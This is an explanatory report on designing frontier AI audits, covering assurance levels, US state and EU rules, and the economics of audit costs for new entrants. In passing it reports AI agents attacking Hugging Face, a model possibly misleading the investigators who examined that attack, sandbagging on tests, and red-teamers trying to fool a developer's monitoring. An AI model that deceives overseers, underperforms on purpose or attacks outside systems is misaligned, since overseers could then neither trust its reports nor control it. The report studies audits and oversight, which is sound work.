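# Designing Frontier AI Audits That Do Not Entrench Incumbent Developers

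## What is a frontier AI audit, and who must undergo one?

In a frontier AI audit, an outside party examines a company that builds the most capable AI models. The auditor uses non-public information to check the company's safety claims and practices against a standard, which may be the company's own published rules, a statute or good industry practice. Accounting firms do comparable work on company finances, but auditing AI companies is a new practice. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such audits. The requirement does not take effect until 2028, so as of December 2026 no state law yet requires a developer to hire an auditor.

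### Frontier models and the companies that make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The fullest proposal for auditing such models is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that already test AI models professionally. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a model as frontier if its performance on broad tests is no more than a year behind the best.

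American lawmakers instead define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26. A developer can calculate this number without testing the model. But the two definitions can cover different models. An efficiently trained model may match the best ones with fewer than 10^26 operations, while an older model trained above the threshold still counts long after newer models have overtaken it.

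A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains a frontier model. The incumbents are the developers that already sell frontier models at scale, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An entrant is a developer without an established position that is trying to build or sell a frontier model. One entrant may have billions of dollars from investors and no sales, while another makes open-weight models, whose numerical parameters (the weights) anyone may download and run. Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of a frontier audit, but they wrote it for closed-weight models, whose weights stay secret. They warn that only part of their scheme carries over to open-weight models, so it fits entrants that make those models poorly.

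### Testing a model, checking compliance, judging adequacy

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that differ in what they can show. Suppose a developer has published a safety framework (its rules for finding and limiting severe risks). The developer promises in the framework to test every new model for skill at cyberattacks and to hold back any model that scores above a set limit.

- An **evaluation** is the test itself. Testers give the model a batch of programs with known flaws and count how many it breaks into.
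- In a **compliance audit**, the auditor checks whether the developer kept its promise. Did staff run the test on the version they released, and did the score stay under the limit?
- In an **adequacy assessment**, the auditor asks whether the promise was good enough. Would this test expose a dangerous model, and is the limit low enough to prevent serious harm?

A developer with an undemanding framework can pass the compliance audit but fail the adequacy assessment. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to assess both compliance and adequacy, and to cover the whole company as well as its models. They hope to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might test a model with a strict safety filter that the company loosens a week later. Or the auditor might find the public product well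 defended while the weights sit on poorly guarded internal servers, from which a thief could take the model and run it without safeguards.

### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders can rely more on an audit when the auditor saw more and took less on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make these differences explicit. In the table, red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or release. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

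| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; the company's own statements | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Achievable; early pilots complete |
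| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial view inside key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety cases; past incidents | Repeats of some company tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for sandbagging; checks that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026, given work on trade-secret protection and standard methods |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and safety communications | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
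| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; full access for several separate audit teams | Verification of hardware; unannounced inspections; attacks on the verification tools themselves | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can reveal dangerous capabilities that appear in standard tests, such as writing working attack code, as well as basic safeguard failures and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will miss capabilities that only skilled and patient testers can draw out, and any system or training run that the company has not mentioned. It also cannot show whether staff do what the documents describe. The auditor relies largely on what the company says, and the conclusion soon becomes outdated.

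At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, which is enough to expose negligence, cherry-picked test results and, in the areas examined, gaps between policy and practice. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so the audit is not enough to expose a hidden training run, a sophisticated fraud or problems in unsampled areas. Only the two upper levels are meant to be reliable even if the company is dishonest.

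Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the lead. They expect costs to rise with each level.

On their timetable, AAL-2 audits should have become possible by the middle of 2026, but there is little public evidence that they did. The best-documented outside inquiry of the year followed an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR, an independent evaluation group, spent six days on the investigation instead of the planned two, and covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. AAL-2 audits include incident records of that sort, but they take months. The investigators also relied on one of OpenAI's own models to read the records. A version of that model had taken part in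 the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies select. This evidence suggests that auditors can routinely deliver only AAL-1 today, with parts of AAL-2 in particular engagements, though it doesn't prove that AAL-2 is out of reach. AAL-3 and AAL-4 remain research goals.

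### Illinois: the first audit mandate

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the act, a company must undergo an annual audit if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first meets both conditions, whichever is later.

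A frontier developer with less revenue has lighter duties. It must publish a short report with each new model, disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework or an auditor. Under the affiliate rule, a small laboratory controlled by a very large company counts as large, which closes one obvious loophole. But a company with ample investment and no sales is exempt from the audit requirement, however powerful its model.

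Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, predicts that these conditions will leave few qualified candidates at first, because accounting firms may lack the AI expertise and AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience.

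The developer still chooses its own auditor, and the audit provisions set no waiting period for people who move between developer and auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period from AAL-2 upward, and at AAL-3 they would have someone other than the audited company pay for the audit.

The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then writes a report covering whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the state of the developer's internal controls.

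Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million after that.

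This amounts to a compliance audit. The developer writes its own framework, including the point at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it. The required contents of the report do not oblige the auditor to test a model, but the audit must follow "best practices", which may come to include testing.

The Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could push auditors further. It is in the same section as the audit duty, so auditors must check compliance with it, and it is hard to judge whether a safety claim is misleading without looking at the evidence behind it. Even then the subject is narrow, because the Act defines "catastrophic risk" as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help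 with a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors look at ordinary errors that harm users and at social harms such as addiction.

### Published frameworks without audits: California and New York

Illinois built its law on two earlier ones that use the same thresholds. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, explains the reasoning behind it. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check. The study adds that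 California still needs to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, review it every year and follow it, or face the same maximum penalties as in Illinois. Earlier drafts required a third-party audit, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

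In both states, the framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins reads this as a commitment the company describes for itself, which falls short of a duty to be audited.

### Who may act as an auditor

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation and the procedure for withdrawing it. Like auditors in Illinois, an IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

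The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI system in California. The main incentive to undergo one is that if someone sues over harm from a model, a court may treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence.

AB 1405 is stricter, but its requirements apply to auditors. The agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only auditors on the registry may audit AI systems for compliance with state law. California's criteria for a trustworthy auditor are due the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first companies that need an auditor will have to choose one with little official guidance.

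Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has told a joint commission to study licensing IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. At the federal level, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a government review of new frontier models, but participation is voluntary. Illinois would let developers satisfy its law by meeting any future federal requirements that include equivalent audits.

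### Examination by a public authority: the European Union

The EU's AI Act relies on a regulator's own powers of inspection. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. It may also evaluate the model, either to check compliance if the documents are insufficient or to investigate Europe-wide risks. To do this, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. The Commission has held these powers since August 2, 2026.

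A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, in place since June 1, can issue a "qualified alert" under the Act when a model poses a concrete Union-level risk. Such an alert, according to TNW, activates the Commission's investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. These examinations happen only when the Commission decides to conduct one, so a European provider faces no yearly examination like the one Illinois has created.

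Audits protect those who cannot inspect a frontier model themselves, including businesses that build on it and people its misuse could harm. But much of an audit's cost is the same regardless of company size, so audits may burden new entrants the most.

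## Why would a fixed audit cost favour large developers?

An audit's fixed cost is the part that does not depend on the developer's size. The auditor has to set up secure access, learn how the developer built its model, run tests and write a report, whether the model has ten thousand users or a billion. Other work grows with the developer, because a larger one usually has more models to test, more staff to interview and more records to sample.

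### The arithmetic

Total audit cost can be written as

C = F + vS

where F is the fixed part, S is the developer's size (here, its annual revenue) and v is the extra audit cost for each additional dollar of revenue. Dividing by S gives the cost burden, the share of revenue that the audit takes:

C/S = F/S + v

As S grows, F/S shrinks toward zero and the burden falls toward v. Suppose F is $2 million and v is 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per dollar. These numbers and the three developers in the table are invented; real prices are in the next section.

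| Annual revenue | Fixed part | Part that grows with size | Total cost | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 million | $0.05 million | $2.05 million | 4.1% |
| $500 million | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | 0.5% |
| $20 billion | $2 million | $20 million | $22 million | 0.11% |

The largest developer pays almost 11 times as many dollars as the smallest, but its burden is about 37 times lighter. Nearly all of the gap in burden comes from the fixed cost, F. If F were only $50,000, the smallest developer's burden would be 0.2% and the largest's would be 0.1%, which would hardly affect competition. A lawmaker who wants to help small developers should therefore focus mainly on the fixed cost.

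The table shows what would happen if every company needed an audit. Under the Illinois law, only the $20 billion company would need one, because the duty starts above $500 million in revenue. The formula divides by revenue, so it doesn't work for a company that has none. It makes more sense to compare that company's audit cost with its spending. A $2 million audit is 1% of a $200 million annual budget.

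Economists describe this advantage of size as increasing returns to scale. *The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023) gives the example of a drug company that needs a minimum number of lawyers' hours to get a product approved. If approval takes 10 workers and the rest make the product, a company with 20 workers has 10 in production. A company with 40 has 30, so doubling the staff triples the output.

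### Who stays out of the market

A heavier burden does not necessarily keep anyone out. A newcomer enters if the profit it expects, allowing for the risk of failure, exceeds the cost of getting in:

pV > K + A

p is the chance of success, V is the present value of the profits that success would bring, K is the cost of building and launching a first model, and A is the present value of all the audits the company expects to pay for. If audits cost $2 million a year and the discount rate is 20% a year, A is $10 million.

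A newcomer with a 20% chance of earning profits worth $1 billion has a pV of $200 million. If K is $150 million, it expects to gain $50 million without the audit and $40 million with it, so it enters either way. If K is $195 million, it expects to gain $5 million without the audit but lose $5 million with it, so the audit keeps it out. The audit deters only companies whose expected gain without it is smaller than A. The loss of competition therefore depends on how many potential entrants are in that range.

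An incumbent faces an easier test. It has already spent K and cannot recover it by leaving, so it stays in the market as long as each year's profit covers that year's audit. It may even gain overall if the audit keeps out a rival that would have taken some of its customers.

The timing of the payment also matters. Suppose a startup's investors want a return of 25% a year. If the startup pays $2 million for an audit now, that money has to bring in $3.9 million after three years. If it pays the $2 million in three years instead, the audit costs only about $1 million in today's money. Investors demand such high returns partly because the startup may fail within those three years and never pay the later bill. An incumbent that can raise money at 8% needs to earn back only $2.5 million after three years on an audit it pays for today.

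A delay can cost much more than the auditor's fee. If the startup spends $10 million a month and waits three months for permission to release its first model, it spends $30 million before it has anything to sell, which is 15 times the fixed audit cost in the example. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model while it waits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that holds back a model for more testing also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

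A study of US hydroelectric licensing decisions from 1978 to 2014, described in a post on LSE's blog, gives a rough sense of scale. The average wait for a license was 4.5 years. Where regulators had more discretion, entrepreneurs received their licenses 22.5% sooner than incumbents, a difference of about a year. That year was worth up to $2.8 million in revenue, based on a maximum of $7,740 a day.

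Opponents of AI regulation argue that compliance costs and delays can kill startups that depend on venture capital. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents this argument and disputes it. The argument is weak against the Illinois law, which exempts independent developers without revenue and lets all developers release models without waiting for an audit. It is stronger against a rule that requires every developer to pass an audit before its first release.

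### Why the effect may be small or even reversed

Building a frontier model is already so expensive that an audit may make little difference. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) lists training costs, scarce high-quality data and competition for talent among the reasons the market is concentrated in a few well-funded companies. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, adds that the big technology companies control much of the computing power and many of the channels through which developers reach customers. If the cost of entry, K, is $1 billion, audits costing $10 million add 1%. Investors can't estimate a startup's prospects to within 1%, so few of their decisions would depend on the audit. But this reasoning applies only to entrants that spend on that scale, because the same audits would be a larger share of the cost of entry for a company that has found a much cheaper way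 to train a capable model.

Large companies may also attract more scrutiny and have to follow more rules. In the formula, v would then rise with S, and the burden could level off or climb again among the largest developers.

An audit can also help an entrant by making it credible. Business customers often can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, so they may stay with a supplier they know. If careful developers pass the audit and careless ones fail, passing gives the entrant some of the trust that an incumbent has built up through years of sales. In the earlier example, raising the chance of success from 20% to 22% would add $20 million to expected profit, twice the cost of the audits.

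*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives some support for this idea. It presents a mathematical model of companies that build products on someone else's AI. Unsafe AI costs these companies money, so the developer can charge them more for a safer system. However, the paper leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the subject of the Illinois audits. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, and customers have less reason to pay to protect them.

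The best evidence on who gains from certification comes from eBay's UK site, where Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014) studied the "top rated seller" badge in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*. The badge raised demand most for sellers with short track records, in crowded markets, and where few competitors had one. The first finding favors entrants, but the other two suggest a smaller benefit in frontier AI, because the market has few sellers and a universal mandate would give every surviving developer the same badge.

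Certification criteria also matter. *Certification, Reputation, and Entry* examines a change in an electronic marketplace's certification policy. Average quality among new sellers rose more in the markets that the change affected most, and some established sellers improved their service to keep their certification.

A small developer that the law exempts from audits can still volunteer for one if it expects the credibility to be worth the price. California's new scheme for designating verification organizations could make such audits easier for customers to trust. A mandate takes away the choice of whether to be audited, so it adds most to the costs of entrants whose customers don't care about the result.

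### What companies spend on compliance

Nobody has measured how the burden of frontier audits varies with company size. Studies of regulation in general are the closest substitute, and their findings conflict on the pattern.

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured how much of each company's wage bill goes to compliance. They identified 829 regulatory tasks in a database of 19,636 occupational tasks, then used them to estimate the share of each occupation's working time spent following government rules. Compliance officers had the highest share, at 34%. They then applied these estimates to wage data from about 1.2 million US workplaces for 2002 to 2014.

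The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by Trebbi and colleagues' narrowest definition and 3.33% by their broadest, which includes taxes. This share rose with firm size until firms had about 500 employees and then fell, whereas fixed costs alone would make it fall steadily. At its peak, the share was 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest. The pattern held when they compared firms within the same industry and state, and when they added the cost of equipment. It also appeared in 14 million job advertisements, where mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large ones did for the same occupation.

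The burden initially rises with firm size, mainly because small firms face lighter legal requirements. Differences in these requirements account for 97% of the gap in burden between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. The burden falls among larger firms at least partly because they can afford specialists, who handle compliance more efficiently. The share of compliance spending that goes to specialists almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that differences in enforcement contribute to the pattern, which weakens the argument that closer scrutiny of large companies evens out the burden.

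These results are compatible with the formula. The smallest firms have a light burden because lawmakers exempted them from many rules, and the study can't show what they would pay without the exemptions. The burden is heaviest for firms that are too big for an exemption but too small to spread the cost. An AI developer that has just crossed a revenue threshold would be in a similar position.

Two gaps in the data matter for audits. Trebbi and colleagues counted only a company's own staff and equipment, leaving out outside advisers and the one-time cost of learning the rules. They cite surveys that put outside advisers at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, so the omission is small for ordinary regulation but serious for frontier audits, where the law requires the developer to hire an outsider. The data also cover only existing companies, so they miss startups that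 gave up because of regulation.

European data show a simpler pattern. The European Investment Bank (EIB, 2025) estimates that wages for compliance staff equal 1.8% of sales at small and medium-sized firms and 0.4% at large ones. More than a fifth of the smaller firms assign over 10% of their staff to compliance. The survey included 11,990 interviews with EU firms outside finance (Ipsos, *EIB Investment Survey 2025*). These results don't necessarily contradict the American study. The bank reports only two size groups, which could hide a peak among mid-sized firms, and it divides by sales, while Trebbi and colleagues divide by wages.

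Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, also found that regulation cost small firms more per employee, with an average of $9,093 compared with $5,246 at large firms. Singla used machine learning to extract these estimates from US regulatory documents issued between 1970 and 2018, mostly for rules on matters such as pollution and workplace safety. Before the early 2000s, though, small firms had lower costs than large ones, so the disadvantage depends on which rules are in force.

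Singla uses government agencies' estimates of what companies will need to spend, mainly on equipment and paperwork. These estimates imply that annual compliance costs have grown by about $1 trillion since 1970, while Trebbi and colleagues' highest total for 2014 is $289 billion. Because the estimates are so far apart, we can have little confidence in the exact ratio between small and large firms. The European and Singla results are probably the better guide to an audit with a high fixed cost and no exemptions, because the American payroll data reflect many rules that small firms don't have to follow.

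### What would count as entrenchment

Corrigan describes a healthy AI market as one that firms can enter and leave fairly easily and in which no single firm has outsized power. An audit duty would entrench incumbents if it made the market less like this. The signs would be fewer entrants, slower growth among small rivals or a larger market share for the leaders than without the duty.

Statistics Canada's *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025) compares industries whose federal rules grew at different speeds. It estimates that a 37% rise in the number of requirements between 2006 and 2021 lowered the rate at which new firms appeared by about one percentage point, or roughly 10%, and the rate at which firms closed by about 5%. The study counts rules of every kind, from reporting forms to outright prohibitions, so it can't isolate the effect of a fixed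 cost.

**Slower growth of small rivals.** Singla compared small and large firms in the same state, industry and year. When regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% at small firms and rose by 1.4% at large ones. The gap between firms with fewer than five employees and those with at least 1,000 was 7.7%. The economists Gutiérrez and Philippon, quoted by the US think tank American Action Forum, found that doubling an index of regulation cut annual growth in the number of small firms by 2.5% relative to large ones. Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards also conclude, in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, that small firms find it harder to cope when regulation grows.

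The last two results use RegData, a database that counts restrictive words in federal rules, and such counts can mislead. Trebbi and colleagues found that RegData showed more regulation of oil and gas after a 2005 law loosened the rules. The Canadian study also found mixed effects by firm size. New rules slowed the growth of output and employment about 20% less at firms with fewer than 100 employees than at larger ones, but reduced investment per worker about 20% more.

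Singla found that industries became more concentrated as regulatory costs rose for small firms relative to large ones. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no such effect, which suggests that the adopted rules were responsible. Singla estimates that regulation explains 31% to 37% of the growth in market power in the United States over the period, though this is a large claim to base on agencies' cost estimates.

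Removing a regulatory cost does not always bring in competitors. Grajzl, Ćorić and Srhoj (2025), in *Deregulation Derailed*, studied the liberalization of service markets in Croatia and found no effect on entry. Productivity rose, but incumbents gained more than newcomers. The reform worked better in sectors where incumbents had been weaker before it. If frontier AI resembles the sectors with strong incumbents, exempting entrants from audits may not bring many more into the market.

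A rising share for the leaders is weak evidence on its own, because customers may prefer the leaders' models or the leaders may have bought more computing power. Singla suggests looking at productivity and entry as well. Productivity should rise with concentration if better products are driving it, whereas barriers keep firms from entering even when the opportunities are good, and productivity may fall.

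Frontier AI has too few developers for the statistical methods in these studies, and one new company could change the entry rate dramatically. Investigators would need to examine individual cases, such as startups that abandoned a model, sold themselves to an incumbent or failed to raise money, and judge how much the audit contributed to each outcome. They would also need to check whether the model was safe, because audits are meant to keep dangerous models off the market, including those from small developers.

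## How much does a frontier audit cost, and for whom is that a lot?

Actual prices for frontier audits are hard to find, partly because some of the best-documented outside assessments were done for free. METR, which did them, accepts model access and free tokens (the units of text used to measure usage) from companies but no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The best way to estimate a price is to add up the costs of an audit's parts.

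### The parts of the bill

| Cost | Fixed part | Part that grows with the number of models | Part that grows with company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor fees | Planning, learning the safety framework, writing the report | Testing each model and its safeguards | More interviews, more records to sample |
| Computing power | Setting up the test software | Separate test runs for each model | More logs for the auditor's software to read |
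| Developer's staff time | Preparing documents, answering basic questions | Explaining how staff trained and tested each model | More teams to involve |
| Secure access | Contracts, vetting of auditors, a protected workspace | A connection to each model | More internal systems to open up |
| Fixing what the audit finds | Writing missing policies | Repairing and retesting a model | Changing controls across more teams and servers |
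| Delay to release | Little | Each release that has to wait | More spending and lost sales per week |

Larger developers pay more in dollars, partly because they release more models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days, or about three a year. If each release needed its own tests, a developer at that pace would pay for about three rounds of testing a year, while an entrant with one model would pay for one.

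Gomez and colleagues also rank audit work by cost. They were writing about internal auditors, but the ranking should hold for outsiders. Checking governance, such as who has the authority to stop a release, costs least because standard audit methods work. Checking security and monitoring systems costs more, though ordinary IT auditors can do much of it. Testing models costs most because it takes scarce specialists and dedicated equipment, and the results go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards.

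The Illinois audit will consist mostly of the cheaper kinds of work unless "best practices" come to include testing. If they do, incumbents will have a head start, because many frontier developers already let outsiders test their models before release and have built much of the setup this requires.

### A $400,000 computing bill

The clearest real figure comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a company's models), which OpenAI supplied. They used the credits to run AI agents that read about 1,300 transcripts of other agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, at a cost of about $300 per transcript.

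The researchers' time probably cost far less than the computing. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reproduces METR's tax filing for 2024, when METR spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. Several technical staff earned around $230,000, including pay from related organizations. Doubling that to cover overheads gives about $2,100 per working day. At that rate, 18 researcher-days on site would cost $38,000, less than a tenth of the computing bill. Even if all three researchers had worked full time for the four weeks between the agreement with OpenAI and publication, their time would have cost about $126,000.

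The credits probably cost OpenAI less than $400,000 to provide, since it was giving away its own product. An entrant that wanted its auditor to use the strongest available model for this kind of reading might have to buy access from an incumbent at full price.

The cost of an incident inquiry is an imperfect guide to the cost of a routine audit, because some differences make the inquiry more expensive and others make it less so. METR had to reconstruct what about 1,200 agents had done over several days, which took an extraordinary amount of reading, while an auditor checking normal operations could take a sample. But METR answered only seven agreed questions. These excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its security, and its plans for preventing a repeat, all of which a full frontier audit would cover. METR also couldn't query the main model involved, so it ran none of the capability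 tests that even an AAL-1 audit includes.

The researchers also saved on labor by accepting lower quality. Their AI agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and often left out the most important findings. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, quoted by TNW, complained of flawed tools making up for "completely inadequate human time". According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A routine audit would therefore probably need less computing per day of work than this inquiry, but many more days.

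METR's other work in 2026 supports this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a one-month assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how staff used six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges for that report, and how one researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to fool its monitoring software. METR staff later spent a few months studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

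Protecting secrets adds to the work. In that later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR then had to describe what was missing without revealing it. Somebody has to negotiate such wording line by line, whatever the company's size.

### What tests and testers cost

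Exam-style tests are cheap, but tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, cost much more. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which runs many agent tests in a standard way, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt.

The average hides a wide range. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the platform, collects prices for testing one model or agent once:

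| Test | What the agent has to do | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that require searching and using tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

Much of the variation in cost within a single test comes from the choice of model and the software around it. Paying more doesn't reliably buy a better result. On one web-browsing test, a setup that cost $1,577 got 40% of the tasks right, while another that cost $171 got 42%. An auditor who picks a poor setup may wrongly conclude that a model can't do something dangerous.

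Repeating tests multiplies these prices. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. An auditor who runs the test once will miss the danger 90% of the time, and one who runs it eight times will still miss it 43% of the time. Hugging Face estimates that running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Running PaperBench eight times would cost more than $75,000 for one agent.

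Shortening the tests helps less than it used to. Researchers have cut some exam-style benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Safety tests may allow even less shortening, because a shorter test can rank models correctly and still leave out the one task that reveals a danger.

These prices cover computing but not the people who design and interpret the tests. METR's Elizabeth Barnes says it needs staff who might otherwise work at frontier developers, so it competes with those developers for talent, largely using donated money. Contributions made up 99.7% of METR's $13.6 million revenue in 2024, and it reported no income from services. It now also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Another nonprofit, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, received $600,000 for computing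 from one funder in July 2026. METR's six-day inquiry would have used two-thirds of that.

### Can better access replace expensive testing?

An auditor who can look inside a model might need fewer tests. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this trade-off on three tasks. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and then varied three resources:

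- **Access** ranged from the audited model's final answer alone, through the probabilities behind the answer, to its hidden layers, which hold the intermediate calculations.
- **Data** was the number of queries or transcripts the probe could use.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe, from about 500 to 200,000 parameters.

They trained and tested probes at every combination of the three, 64 times each. If two combinations gave equally accurate audits, an auditor could trade one resource for another.

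The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models that each sorted cases into two classes. More queries and bigger probes reduced the error by up to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is calculated from the model's average outputs for each group, and an outsider can already see those outputs.

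In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe with access only to the final answer did no better than guessing, however much data or compute it had. Each query beyond about 100 per model added little.

For the third task, the probe had to tell whether a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the average accuracy score was 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding one hidden layer raised it to 0.98, and the score with that layer was still 0.92 when only 100 transcripts were used. Further layers added almost nothing. Mistral was the only model for which more data could make up for the missing layers.

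The third result suggests that auditors could save money by examining one more layer of the model and collecting 2,900 fewer transcripts. At the leaderboard's average of less than $2 per attempt, this would save about $5,000, which hardly matters. At the $300 per transcript that METR's inquiry cost, it would save almost $900,000. The savings would therefore be largest in audits that examine long records of agents at work. This approach would also suit open-weight developers, since anyone who downloads their models can already see every layer.

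But there are good reasons to doubt that the exchange rate would hold in a real audit. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each. In the third, the probes learned from labeled examples of lies that researchers had instructed the models to tell, but an auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception has no such examples. When Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More transcripts often lowered the score, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training data. An auditor who tested less because a probe had done well on familiar lies could miss important lies of other kinds.

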